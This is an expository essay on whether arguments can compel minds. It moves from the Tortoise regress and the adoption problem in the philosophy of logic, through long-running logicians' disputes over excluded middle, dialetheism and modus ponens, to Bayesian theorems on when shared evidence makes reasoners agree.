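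Paul Boghossian argued in *Blind Reasoning* (2003) that people can be justified in using modus ponens without first having an argument for it. On his account, being disposed to reason this way is part of having the concept "if". Someone without the disposition couldn't even ask whether to trust the rule, so nobody can fairly be blamed for relying on it before answering that question. Tonk shows that this can't hold for every concept, and Boghossian limited the entitlement to non-defective concepts. Critics have replied that some experts fully understand "if" and still reject modus ponens.

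In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) allow that understanding a word may require a disposition to infer in a certain way, or may only give a thinker enough reason to do so. Someone could understand "taller than" without having noticed that if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. She can work it out just by thinking about what "taller than" means.

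If Boghossian is right, the Tortoise may not understand C, because it never infers anything from a sentence containing "if". Achilles missed this possibility. If the Tortoise doesn't understand C, it accepts C only in the sense that it lets Achilles write it down. That would explain why adding premises has no effect, but it wouldn't help Achilles get the Tortoise to accept Z.

### Kripke's adoption problem

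By 1951 Quine had come to think that people could revise logic for the same sort of reasons as they revise physics. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or not true. In a 1974 lecture, which *Mind* published in edited form fifty years later, Saul Kripke replied that Quine's own objection to conventions applied here too. People can't adopt a basic rule of logic as a hypothesis, because they would already need the rule to draw any consequences from the hypothesis.

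Romina Padró developed the point in her 2015 dissertation and named it the adoption problem. *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, written under her present name, Birman, divides adoption into two phases. A person first accepts a logical principle, and then starts to infer in accordance with it because they have accepted it. The problem is that, for certain basic principles, someone who already infers that way doesn't need to adopt the principle, and someone who doesn't infer that way can't adopt it.

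The standard example uses universal instantiation, the rule that takes a reasoner from "all Fs are G" to "this F is G". Harry has never reasoned this way, but he is cooperative and believes what he is told. He believes that all ravens are black. There is a raven in a closed box, and when asked whether it is black, he says he doesn't know. His teacher then tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes that too. Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, set out the two inferences that he would now have to make:

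1. Every universal statement implies each of its instances. "All ravens are black" is a universal statement. So "all ravens are black" implies each of its instances.
2. All ravens are black. This is a raven. So this raven is black.

The principle was supposed to help Harry make the second inference, which he couldn't make before the lesson. But to use the principle, he has to make the first inference, from a claim about every universal statement to a claim about one of them. That is also universal instantiation, so he is stuck.

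Kripke and Padró allow that hearing the principle might cause someone in Harry's position to start reasoning correctly. Fairbank and Hlobil point out that a pill or a blow to the head might do the same, and defenders of the adoption problem ask why the change should count as any more rational when hearing the principle causes it.

### Which rules can a person adopt?

Harry's difficulty doesn't extend to every rule. Cohnitz and Nicolai imagine a pupil who can't infer "something is white" from "this piece of paper is white". The teacher offers the principle that if a predicate is true of a particular thing, then it is true of something. The pupil accepts the principle, sees that the paper is white, and concludes that something is white. To do this he has to apply the principle to the paper and use modus ponens, but he doesn't have to use the rule he is learning. Cohnitz and Nicolai conclude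 that people who already have some basic reasoning skills can rationally revise their logic, though they accept that no one could adopt those basic skills in this way.

Boghossian and Wright object to the assumption that following a rule always involves drawing an inference from a statement of the rule. If every inference required a rule to guide it, and all such guidance required a further inference, nobody could finish an inference. A tennis player who has decided to come to the net after her first serve can act on that plan without deducing from it what to do on each point. Perhaps Harry could follow the principle just as directly.

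They then find a different obstacle, which is that any statement of universal instantiation contains "all" or an equivalent, and Harry has to interpret it with whatever understanding of "all" he has. He might be able to look at a tray and report that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers. If his understanding already commits him to instantiation, the lesson only brings out that commitment. If it doesn't, he won't learn the new practice from the sentence, because he will read "all" in his old way.

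Nava (2025), in *Adopting an Inference Rule*, answers that adoption takes time. A beginner at chess has a knight on b3 and wonders whether it can go to c5. She recites the rule for knights, counts two squares up and one across, and concludes that it can. At this stage she is using other rules, such as modus ponens, together with a sentence about knights. Using the knight rule itself, in Nava's sense, requires seeing the move in a single step. She has adopted the rule only when, after enough repetitions, she no longer needs the sentence.

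In Nava's view, people can learn even universal instantiation this way if they start with some restricted version of it. Suppose Harry could instantiate claims about sentences but not claims about birds. From the principle about universal statements, he could infer that "this raven is black" is true if "all ravens are black" is, and then work out the raven's colour. With practice he would skip the intermediate step. Nava holds that no particular restricted version is indispensable, and so that every familiar rule of logic can be adopted. This is a good answer for a Harry with a gap in his logic, but it doesn't help a Harry who can't instantiate anything, because he has no restricted version to start with.

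Even Harry might be trained to infer. According to Fairbank and Hlobil, Devitt and Roberts's *Changing Our Logic* (2023) treats inferring as a practical skill, which Harry could learn from a coach who tells him what to infer and when until he can manage alone. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (2025), a master's thesis, attributes Harry's trouble to his not having the concept "all" and proposes that he learn it by playing a game of seeking and finding. Children presumably learn much of their logic in a similar way. But a coach who drills Harry is changing how he reasons, and until the drill has worked she isn't giving him an argument he can follow. So these replies make it easier to believe that a strange mind could come to accept a given argument, but they don't give the argument itself any power over that mind before the training.

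### From judgment to action

In *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995), the British philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that facts and reasoning alone cannot determine what someone does, because deliberation always needs something further, which no fact or argument supplies, to move the will.

A smoker, for instance, believes that she ought to stop but lights another cigarette. A friend adds the premise that if she ought to stop, she has decisive reason to stop. She agrees and keeps smoking. He adds that rational people do what they have decisive reason to do, and she agrees with that too. She might be weak-willed, or she might be like the amoralist, who makes moral judgments but is indifferent to them. In either case, another premise about what she ought to do gives her another belief but doesn't make her stop.

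Blackburn writes in Hume's tradition, in which the missing element is something like a desire or a concern. But Korsgaard used a similar regress in 1997 for a Kantian purpose. She argued that if the requirement to take the means to one's ends were just another fact that agents knew, they would need a further requirement to apply it. She concluded that a commitment to the requirement must be part of having a will. The regress therefore supports the claim that something other than a belief has to move the smoker, but it does not settle whether the Humean or the Kantian account of that element is right.

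### Minds already in motion

In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies both regresses to minds in general. He writes that the Tortoise lacks a "dynamic", meaning a process that happens in a thinking system rather than data stored in it. The relevant process adds Y to the system's beliefs whenever the system already believes X and "if X, then Y". A rock has no such process, and adding premises will not give it one.

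Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" to apply the regress to action. A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks, but it will do nothing unless it also has a process that turns plans labelled "fuzzle" into movements. Believing that it would be fuzzle to act on such labels doesn't help. Neither does a proof that minds with the process are more fuzzle than minds without it, unless the listener already tends to replace its own code with code it believes is more fuzzle. So the regress also applies to reflective minds. An argument can lead a mind to revise itself only if the mind is already disposed to respond to arguments in that way.

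One reader of the post objected that the Tortoise could now demand a second dynamic telling it to run the first, then a third, and so on. This objection confuses the dynamic, which is a process, with a sentence about it that the Tortoise could decline to accept. If the process is running in the Tortoise's head, the Tortoise has already drawn the conclusion.

On the causal reading, an argument can persuade only a mind that already has some disposition to infer, and it can change what that mind does only if the mind also has some disposition to act on its conclusions. The regress doesn't establish how many physically possible minds lack any given disposition. Yudkowsky's main argument, about the variety of minds, addresses that question. The regress also does little to weaken the rational reading, because the Tortoise's refusal gives nobody a reason to doubt Z.

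Another commenter complained that having to start somewhere doesn't mean that one has started in the right place. That is true, but some starting places are still better than others. A mind that reasoned with tonk could infer "the river is boiling" from "the river is cold", and could be injured by acting on such conclusions. Modus ponens, at least in ordinary cases, never leads from truths to a falsehood, whether or not a particular mind can appreciate this. Similarly, people have to use their eyes to check their eyesight, yet some people see better than others. A rule for turning judgments into actions is harder to grade, because truth is no longer the obvious test. Hume thought the only way to correct such a rule was to correct the person's beliefs, while Kant thought there was a further standard.

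## Disagreement among logicians about logic since 1908

Unlike Carroll's Tortoise, which never explains why it won't accept the conclusion, several logicians have refused inferences that most people find obvious and explained why at length. Their disputes are a good test of whether reflection brings minds together. If argument can settle basic disagreements anywhere, it should settle them among logicians, who write out their premises and rules, spend years learning to spot mistakes, and rarely stand to gain money or power from the answer.

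Each dissenter rejects part of classical logic, the system in most textbooks, which treats every statement as either true or false and none as both.

### Brouwer and excluded middle

In 1908 the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer argued that mathematicians should not rely on the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A", when they reason about infinite collections. He thought that mathematics consists of mental constructions, and that a mathematical statement is true only if someone can carry out the construction it calls for. On this view, which became known as intuitionism, a proof of "A or B" must include a proof of A or a proof of B. A proof of "not-A" must show that any proof of A would lead to a contradiction.

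Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. In 1908 nobody could prove or refute it, so by Brouwer's standard nobody was entitled to assert "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not". Anyone who asserted the law of excluded middle for every statement would in effect be claiming to have a method for solving every mathematical problem. Brouwer accepted the law for finite collections because their members can be checked one at a time. For example, someone could check whether each even number from four to a thousand is the sum of two primes.

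Anyone who rejects the law of excluded middle must also give up some proofs. One example is a classical proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If that number is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, then raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2, and that is an example. An intuitionist objects that this proof hasn't produced an example, because it doesn't determine which case holds. She would accept a different proof, which uses the fact that √2 raised to the power log₂9 is exactly 3. Other theorems have no proof that she would accept, including the usual statement that a continuous curve which starts below zero and ends above it must equal zero somewhere.

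Intuitionists don't accept excluded middle as a general law, but they don't call it false either, and they can even prove that it has no counterexamples. Suppose that "A or not-A" fails for some statement A. If A held, "A or not-A" would hold too, so A can't hold, which means not-A. But then "A or not-A" holds. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so not-not-(A or not-A). A classical logician then removes the double negation to get excluded middle. An intuitionist does not take this last step, because she thinks that showing a statement to be irrefutable falls short of proving it. The dispute can therefore be stated as a disagreement about one rule, double negation elimination, which allows the inference from not-not-A to A.

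David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the time, compared taking the law of excluded middle away from mathematicians to forbidding a boxer to use his fists. In 1928 he had Brouwer removed from the editorial board of a major journal. Most mathematicians still use classical logic, but perhaps more because its methods are convenient than because anyone refuted Brouwer.

### Priest and true contradictions

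The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a *dialetheia* as a true sentence whose negation is also true. The British philosopher Graham Priest has argued since 1979 that dialetheias exist. His best-known example is the liar paradox, in which L is the sentence "L is not true".

1. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the same goes for every other sentence.
2. So L is true if and only if L is not true.
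3. Suppose that L is true. Then, by 2, L is not true, which contradicts the supposition. So L is not true.
4. But then, by 2, L is true.
5. So L is both true and not true.

Giving up excluded middle doesn't block the derivation, which never uses it. Step 3 relies only on the principle that a supposition leading to a contradiction is refuted, which intuitionists accept.

Most logicians look for a mistake in the first two steps. Alfred Tarski, a Polish logician, proposed in the 1930s that a language should not contain its own word for "true". Others hold that L is neither true nor false. Priest replies to Tarski that English obviously does contain the word "true". He answers the others with the sentence "this sentence is either false or neither true nor false". If that sentence is neither, then it is true, which is again a contradiction.

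The traditional objection to accepting a contradiction is that every statement would follow from it, a result logicians call explosion. Suppose that A and not-A are both true, and let B be "the moon is made of cheese". Since A is true, "A or B" is true. But not-A is also true, which rules out A and leaves B. The same steps would work for any other statement in place of B.

Priest rejects the last step. In his system LP (for "logic of paradox"), a sentence can be true only, false only, or both. An inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are all at least true to a conclusion that is false only. Now let A be both true and false, as Priest thinks L is, and let B be false only. "A or B" is at least true because A is, and "not-A" is at least true because A is also false. Since B is false only, the inference from "A or B" and "not-A" to B is invalid, and the contradiction does not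 imply B. The inference can fail only when A is both true and false, so Priest accepts its use where people have no reason to expect a contradiction.

This solution makes modus ponens fail when "if A, then B" is equivalent to "not-A or B", as it is in classical logic. With the same values as before, A and "not-A or B" are at least true, but B is only false. To keep modus ponens, Priest needs a different account of "if". LP validates excluded middle and rejects explosion, whereas standard intuitionistic logic rejects excluded middle and keeps explosion, so the two kinds of dissenter also disagree with each other.

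Jean-Yves Beziau argued that LP commits its users to trivialism, the thesis that every proposition is true. Martin (2018) replies in *In Defence of Dialetheism* that Beziau confuses being true in an interpretation with being true. LP does allow an interpretation that makes every sentence true, but an interpretation is a mathematical device for testing inferences, and allowing one doesn't commit anybody to thinking that every sentence is actually true.

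### McGee and the 1980 election

Modus ponens might seem safer than either of the laws that Brouwer and Priest rejected. In 1985 the American philosopher Vann McGee published what he took to be a counterexample to it. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls had the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter. John Anderson, another Republican, was running as an independent and was a distant third. Someone who had read the polls had good reason to believe both of these premises:

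- If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
- A Republican will win.

By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. But nobody who had read the polls would believe that, because if Reagan lost, Carter would almost certainly win.

The gap is large if, for example, Reagan has a 70% chance of winning, Carter 25% and Anderson 5%. The first premise is certain, since Reagan and Anderson are the only Republicans running. The second has a probability of 75%. Reagan loses in 30% of cases and Anderson wins in 5%, so if Reagan loses, Anderson's chance of winning is only one in six.

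One defence of modus ponens uses the classical account of "if". The conclusion then means "either Reagan or Anderson will win", which is 75% probable, the same as the second premise. But the account also makes "if Reagan doesn't win, a racehorse will" at least 70% probable, because it counts that sentence as true whenever Reagan wins. Few people think "if" works like that in English.

A short proof that Allan Gibbard published a few years before McGee's paper helps to explain why every response has a cost. Many people would like to hold all of the following:

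- Modus ponens is valid for every conditional.
- "If A, then if B, C" means the same as "if A and B, then C".
- "If A, then B" is a stronger claim than "not-A or B".

The three claims can't all be true. "If both A and (not-A or B), then B" is a logical truth. By the second claim, so is "if (not-A or B), then if A, B". By modus ponens, the first claim, anyone who knows that not-A or B can then infer "if A, B". So "if A, B" isn't stronger than "not-A or B", which contradicts the third claim. McGee gave up modus ponens for conditionals whose second part is another conditional, but kept it for simple ones. Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals gives up the second claim, and the classical account gives up the third. The experts agree that the three claims are incompatible, but that doesn't settle which one to drop. They are in the position of Harman's reasoner outside the dark bakery, but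 they have no equivalent of looking through the window to check.

### What philosophers report believing

The 2020 PhilPapers survey gives some idea of how opinion divides outside these specialist debates. It went to 7,685 academic philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. According to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, the question was just "Logic: classical or non-classical?" Of those who answered, 53.6% accepted or leaned towards classical logic, 26.4% did so for non-classical logic, and 24.2% gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse both options. Counting only people who chose a single option, 48.7% favoured classical logic and 21.8% non-classical.

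The percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* exclude people who skipped a question or felt insufficiently familiar with it. That left about 1,400 respondents for this question, most of whom were not logicians. The question was also crude, since someone might use classical logic for physics and another logic for vague words. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, concede that the survey's options were often neither exclusive nor exhaustive, and 35 respondents wrote in that they were pluralists, who hold that more than one logic is correct. On a separate question, with fewer respondents, 71.4% said that true contradictions are impossible and 12.4% said that some actually exist.

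Opinion wasn't moving towards unanimity either. In departments comparable to those surveyed in 2009, non-classical logic gained 6.7 points on the survey's measure of swing, one of the largest changes on any question. It gained 4.8 points among people who answered in both years, so hiring younger philosophers doesn't explain the whole change.

### Whether dissenters change the subject

Quine thought that the two sides in disputes like these mean different things by their logical words. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) he argued that someone who accepts both a sentence and its negation has stopped using "not" to mean *not*, and so has changed the subject. Similarly, an American and an Englishman who argue about whether footballers may carry the ball are talking about different games. If Quine is right, Brouwer and Hilbert may not have disagreed about any logical law.

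If Quine is right, everyone who is talking about negation agrees on its basic laws, but only because anyone who rejected them would count as talking about something else. This trivial agreement would give a classical logician no way to persuade an intuitionist, and would only require the two to use different words.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson has given two replies. Andersen (2023), in *Uniqueness and Logical Disagreement (Revisited)*, sets out the first, which builds on a result that J. H. Harris published in 1982. Classical logicians and intuitionists share two rules for "not". Anything follows from A and not-A together, and if supposing A leads to a contradiction, then not-A follows. Suppose a language has two negations that both obey these rules, not₁ for the classical logician and not₂ for the intuitionist. If not₁-A holds, then supposing A gives a contradiction, and not₂-A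 follows by the first rule. Supposing A has now led to both A and not₂-A, so by the second rule not₂-A follows from not₁-A alone. The same steps work in the other direction, so the two negations are equivalent, and if one obeys double negation elimination, so does the other. Andersen concludes that the two logicians are describing the same operation and that at most one of them is right about it.

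The proof is correct, but an intuitionist could refuse to add classical negation to her language, since she may doubt that its rules make sense. The proof also doesn't show that Priest means the same by "not" as everyone else, because he rejects the first rule.

Williamson's other reply, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), is more general. Some philosophers hold that accepting certain inferences is part of understanding the words in them, as Boghossian does for modus ponens and "if". Williamson points to McGee, a distinguished logician and native English speaker who understands "if" as well as anyone and still rejects an instance of modus ponens. A competent speaker can reject even the most trivial sentence. Williamson imagines a man who rejects "every vixen is a vixen" because he thinks it implies that there are vixens and believes, from a conspiracy theory on the internet, that foxes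 have never existed. Despite his strange opinions, he speaks English, and other speakers can argue with him in it.

Boghossian's supporters can limit their claim to simple cases, where McGee accepts modus ponens like everybody else. Carroll's Tortoise refuses to infer even in those cases, so it is much more likely than McGee not to understand "if". There may therefore be some inferences that nobody can reject wholesale while understanding the words, but the inferences that logicians dispute are not among them.

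### Arguing without common ground

If the experts do understand each other, their failure to agree needs another explanation. The American philosopher Robert Fogelin, who helped defend modus ponens against McGee in 1986, had offered one the year before. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson 2020) reconstructs his reasoning. When two people argue about which road to take home from the shops, "I want to pick up the fish last" counts as a reason only because both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish. Ordinary argument relies on many such shared, unstated beliefs and preferences. In a deep disagreement, the parties disagree about principles so basic that they lack this shared background, and Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure could resolve it. His example was abortion, where a belief about the status of the foetus is often part of a whole religious way of life.

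Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that a rational resolution is always available. If neither side has better evidence, both should suspend judgment, and then they no longer disagree. Henderson objects that this gives them consensus without the common ground that Fogelin was asking about, and Feldman allowed that the issue would stay open.

Suspending judgment also works badly in logic. If a classical logician and an intuitionist both suspend judgment about double negation elimination, neither can use the rule in a proof, so both have to reason as intuitionists do. This requires the classical logician to give up everything that was in dispute, while the intuitionist only has to drop her opinion of the rule.

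Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two ideas in Fogelin's paper. The first is that some beliefs are beyond rational assessment, so nobody could give a good reason for or against them. One argument for this starts from Aristotle's principle that premises must be more certain than what they support. If so, nothing could support a belief that is already as certain as a belief can be. The second idea is that every belief can be justified, but neither side can accept the other's reasons.

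The influential American philosopher David Lewis took a position close to Aristotle's principle when he declined to contribute to a book on whether contradictions can be true. In a letter published in the book in 2004, he explained that a debate needs common ground, and that any principles he shared with his opponents were much less certain than the law of non-contradiction. Priest could hardly have persuaded him with an argument, because Lewis would always have been surer that the conclusion was false than that the premises were true.

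Fogelin's thesis was about real disputes, but few people had tested it on one. Ben Martin did so in *Searching for Deep Disagreement in Logic* (2019), using the dispute over true contradictions. He argues that this dispute is an example of one of several kinds of deep disagreement, but that the parties can still give each other rationally compelling reasons. The literature on the liar paradox makes this believable, because each side can recognise the other's good points. Classical logicians admit that the paradox needs a solution and that some of the proposed solutions look contrived, and Priest admits that he has to explain why contradictions don't spread. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, likewise concludes that argument has a crucial role in resolving deep disagreements, though a different one from its role in ordinary disputes.

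Martin's result counts against Fogelin's claim that deep disagreements are rationally irresolvable, at least for disputes of this kind. But a reason can be compelling, in the sense that the other side has to take it into account, and still be too weak to settle a dispute. Nobody has yet produced a reason that settled this dispute.

### Whether the evidence permits only one logic

On the rational reading of "compel", whether a dispute persists matters less than whether one side is breaking a norm. Many epistemologists accept a uniqueness thesis, which in Jonathan Matheson's formulation says that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude (belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment) towards any proposition. If this is true, two people who have the same evidence but disagree can't both be justified.

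Andersen offers a counterexample in which two logicians, one classical and one intuitionist, find a deduction on a blackboard. The second-to-last line is not-not-C and the last is C. Everything above the last line is their shared evidence. The classical logician believes C, and the intuitionist suspends judgment. Andersen holds that both are justified.

The obvious objection is that only one logic is correct, so the evidence supports only one attitude, even if nobody knows which. Andersen replies that this begs the question against pluralists. His other main opponents say that the evidence is not shared, because lines on a blackboard support nothing until someone adopts a logic. He answers that this would save the thesis but defeat its purpose. The thesis was meant to settle what people should think when they disagree, and it would now apply only among people who already share a logic.

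Andersen's example is less decisive than he suggests. The uniqueness thesis is about what the evidence supports, whoever is looking at it. If classical logic is correct, the lines above C guarantee C, and the intuitionist is withholding belief from something her evidence establishes, however understandable her mistake. Calling her fully justified assumes that more than one logic is acceptable or that justification depends on the logic one has adopted. So the example doesn't show that the rational reading fails for proofs that use double negation elimination, but it does show that anyone who says such a proof rationally requires every mind to accept its conclusion needs a separate argument for classical logic.

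### Logic as a test of convergence

The disputes count against the idea that reflection reliably produces agreement. Logicians have argued over excluded middle for 118 years and over true contradictions for nearly fifty. They have read each other's work, replied to it and corrected their own mistakes, so the usual explanations for disagreement (ignorance, haste and poor reasoning) are implausible here. On the causal reading, then, the classical arguments for the disputed laws do not compel everyone who understands them.

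However, the same logicians agree almost completely about what follows within each system. Intuitionists can follow classical proofs, and classical logicians accept that excluded middle is not provable in intuitionistic logic. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that whenever A is provable in classical propositional logic, not-not-A is provable in intuitionistic logic, and both sides use his theorem. They also agree about whether a fully formal proof is correct. Checking one means seeing whether each line in a finite list follows by a stated rule, and Brouwer accepted excluded middle for finite checks of this kind. Programs such as Lean now do the checking, and Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, so an intuitionist can see whether it uses any she rejects.

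Logicians on different sides of these disputes still agree on many particular results. Intuitionists, for example, accept Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, because it gives a method for finding a prime missing from any finite list of primes. Dissenters from classical logic also rely on it more than their official views suggest. *Logical Disagreement* (Andersen 2023) uses the term "logical akrasia", from the Greek for weakness of will, for cases in which a logician uses a stronger logic to prove results about the one she prefers.

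People who design a new logic usually try to keep the inferences they already trust, so agreement among nearly all systems on an inference does not seem to confirm it in the way that matching readings from different instruments confirm a measurement. Andersen finds the comparison with instruments appealing but doubts that logics are independent in the required way.

Logicians do agree about formal systems, but their agreement concerns conditional claims of the form "given these rules, this follows". It doesn't oblige anyone to adopt the rules, as the regress of rules would suggest. An intuitionist can check every line of a classical proof, agree that it follows the classical rules, and still decline to believe the theorem.

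The logicians active in each dispute are also a small sample, and nearly all of them learned classical logic first, often from similar textbooks. This shared training makes their disagreements more striking, but it may also partly explain what they agree on. Because they are all human, their agreement is weak evidence about minds very different from ours. No logician has had more than a few decades to think, which may be too short. European mathematicians were still arguing in the eighteenth century about whether negative numbers made sense, after many lifetimes of discussion, and the argument then died out.

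## Theorems since 1954 on when reasoners must come to agree

Since 1954, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about when new evidence must bring people to agree. Such evidence keeps arriving in many disagreements about facts, though more data can't settle logicians' dispute about excluded middle. Most of the theorems are about Bayesian reasoners, who give each claim a probability and follow a fixed rule for changing it when they learn something.

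### Four people and an urn

An urn contains red and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, shows it to everybody and puts it back. Each onlooker starts with a prior, the probabilities she assigns to the possible proportions before seeing any draws. She updates them by Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each proportion by the probability of the observed draws given that proportion, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

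Maya starts by treating every proportion as equally likely, a prior that statisticians call Beta(1,1). Tom starts with Beta(1,9), which heavily favours white. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, gives the updating rule for such priors. Someone who starts with Beta(*a*,*b*) and sees *r* red balls in *n* draws gives the next ball a probability of (*a* + *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*) of being red, as if she had seen *a* red balls and *b* white ones before the first draw. Maya's probability of red therefore starts at 1/2 and Tom's at 1/10. After 80 red balls in 100 draws, Maya's is 81/102, or about 0.79, and Tom's is 81/110, or about 0.74.

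Victor is certain that each draw is independently red with probability 1/4. He then sees exactly 80 red balls in 100 draws, which has a chance of about one in 10³⁰ under that assumption. But he gave no probability to any other explanation, so Bayes' rule leaves his certainty unchanged, and he attributes the result to luck.

Maya's forecasts follow a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the eighteenth century. After four red balls and one white, it makes the probability of another red 5/7. Iris says 2/7, because she adds one to the number of *white* balls where Laplace added one to the number of red. The more often red comes up, the less she expects it. (Yudkowsky has used minds with priors like hers to argue that no argument persuades every possible mind.)

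Iris's probabilities are consistent with one another. They would be correct for an urn that starts with one ball of each colour and gains a ball of the opposite colour after every draw. But she can't consistently make these forecasts while believing that the contents of the urn never change.

| | Chance of red on the first draw | After 80 red in 100 | After 800 red in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
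| Tom | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Victor | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Iris | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Maya and Tom start with very different forecasts but nearly agree after 100 draws. Maya and Iris end up almost 60 points apart, even though they start with the same forecast and see the same balls.

### When shared evidence is enough

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave an early general account of why people like Maya and Tom converge in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, restate his result that a Bayesian who gives the truth a probability above zero will eventually learn it if the evidence is informative. Two such people who see the same evidence must therefore eventually agree.

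Suppose everyone knows that an urn is either three-quarters red or one-quarter red. Each red ball drawn triples the odds that the urn is mostly red, and each white ball cuts them to a third. A sceptic starts at a million to one against "mostly red". If she is wrong, 100 draws will produce about 75 red balls and 25 white, which multiplies her odds by 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, and leaves her practically certain that the urn is mostly red. Enough draws would overcome any prior above zero in the same way, but a prior of exactly zero never changes, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

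In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem, which doesn't require the observations to be independent or the possibilities to come from a short list. Let P and Q be two people's probability distributions over endless series of observations, and suppose that every event with zero probability under P also has zero probability under Q. Let *d*ₙ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the whole future after both have seen the same *n* observations. Then the person with Q is certain that *d*ₙ will shrink to zero as *n* grows. If the reverse also holds, so that neither person rules out anything the other thinks possible, both are certain of it.

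QuantEcon's proof tracks the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to everything observed so far. Whenever their forecasts differ, the next observation changes this ratio, because one person thought it more likely than the other did. The condition on zero probabilities guarantees that the ratio converges to a positive, finite number, which can happen only if the forecasts converge too. After 80 red balls in 100 draws, for example, Maya had given the exact sequence about 13,600 times the probability that Tom had. If four-fifths of the draws continue to be red, the ratio approaches about 43,400.

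Merging can be slow. QuantEcon simulated two people with opposite priors who watch 600 flips of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. By the end, their forecasts for the next flip differ by about one percentage point, but *d*ₙ, which covers all future events, is still 0.23. By QuantEcon's approximation, *d*ₙ would take roughly 340,000 flips to fall to 0.01.

According to the lecture, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not strictly apply to this coin. Both people spread their probability over all possible biases, so each gave zero probability to a bias of exactly 0.65. A different theorem explains why their opinions merge anyway. Blackwell and Dubins showed what each person must expect, which is weaker than showing what will happen in a world neither person anticipated.

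Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the result as agreement among all rational agents who are "not too opinionated". Victor is too opinionated, and so is Iris, even though she gives every finite run of colours some probability. Her prior makes her certain that the share of red draws will approach one half, while Maya gives every exact share, including one half, zero probability. So the two disagree as much as possible about the endless future, with *d*ₙ equal to one from the start, although they give the same forecast for the first draw. In general, if neither of two ideal Bayesians rules out any finite run that the other allows, each must be certain that *d*ₙ will converge to either zero or one, meaning that their opinions will either merge completely or polarize completely.

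*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that opinions typically fail to merge, in a technical sense of "typical" that covers all possible pairs of priors. It concludes that a theory of learning needs substantive restrictions on what people believe at the start, preferably drawn from experiments on human behaviour. Humans may well satisfy such restrictions, since they have similar brains and live in the same world. The result is a bigger problem for the hope that evidence will bring all physically possible minds to agree.

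### Agreeing about the signals but not the world

Even when Blackwell and Dubins's condition holds, people may disagree about the question they care about. Suppose that two neighbours each think it 50% likely that a factory is polluting their river. One is sure that the local inspector's reports are right nine times out of ten. The other is sure that the inspector takes bribes and that his reports are wrong nine times out of ten. After three independent reports that the water is clean, the first neighbour is over 99.8% confident that the river is clean, and the second is just as confident that it is polluted. Yet their forecasts of the evidence have merged perfectly, because they give identical probabilities to every future report.

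Neither neighbour has broken Bayes' rule. One of them is badly wrong about the inspector, but they can't tell which from his reports alone. They would need other evidence, such as a water sample they both trusted.

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether people still come to agree when they have nearly the same view of their evidence and only slight doubt about it. In their model, two people see the same endless series of signals, each *a* or *b*, and want to know whether the world is in state A or B.

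In a version with made-up figures, Ruth is almost sure that the signal matches the state 75% of the time, give or take a quarter of a percentage point, and Sam is almost sure that the rate is 76%, with the same margin. Both leave a tiny probability that the rate could be anything. Ruth initially gives state A a probability of 1/3, and Sam gives it 2/3.

If 75% of the signals turn out to be *a*, Ruth becomes almost certain of A. Sam expected 76% in state A and 24% in state B. After millions of signals he can no longer blame chance for the difference, so he turns to the possibility that the rate could be anything. On that assumption, 75% is no more likely in state A than in state B, so Sam returns to his initial probability of 2/3 for A. If the share is 76% instead, Sam becomes almost certain of A and Ruth returns to her initial 1/3. Whatever the share, at least one of them learns nothing,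 and their final opinions are at least 1/3 apart. This remains true however small their initial doubt about the rates they expect. Beforehand, each is nearly certain of learning the truth and that the other will not.

Sam's behaviour looks strange, since a sensible person who expected 76% would still count 75% as strong evidence for A. The paper therefore also considers smoother kinds of doubt, where the outcome depends on how quickly probability falls away from the expected rate. If it falls as fast as in a normal distribution, people with slight doubts still end up agreeing. If it falls more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, two people who both start at 1/2 can end up apart. On one version of the paper's formula, people who expect rates of 60% and 90% finish about 26 points apart, but people who expect 75% and 76% finish less than a twentieth of a point apart. The largest disagreements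 therefore require either sharp-edged doubts like Sam's or a real difference over what the evidence means.

The paper also shows that people with slight doubts can nearly agree for a long time before their views diverge, because the first few thousand signals don't test anyone's assumptions about the exact rate. That may be long enough for practical purposes.

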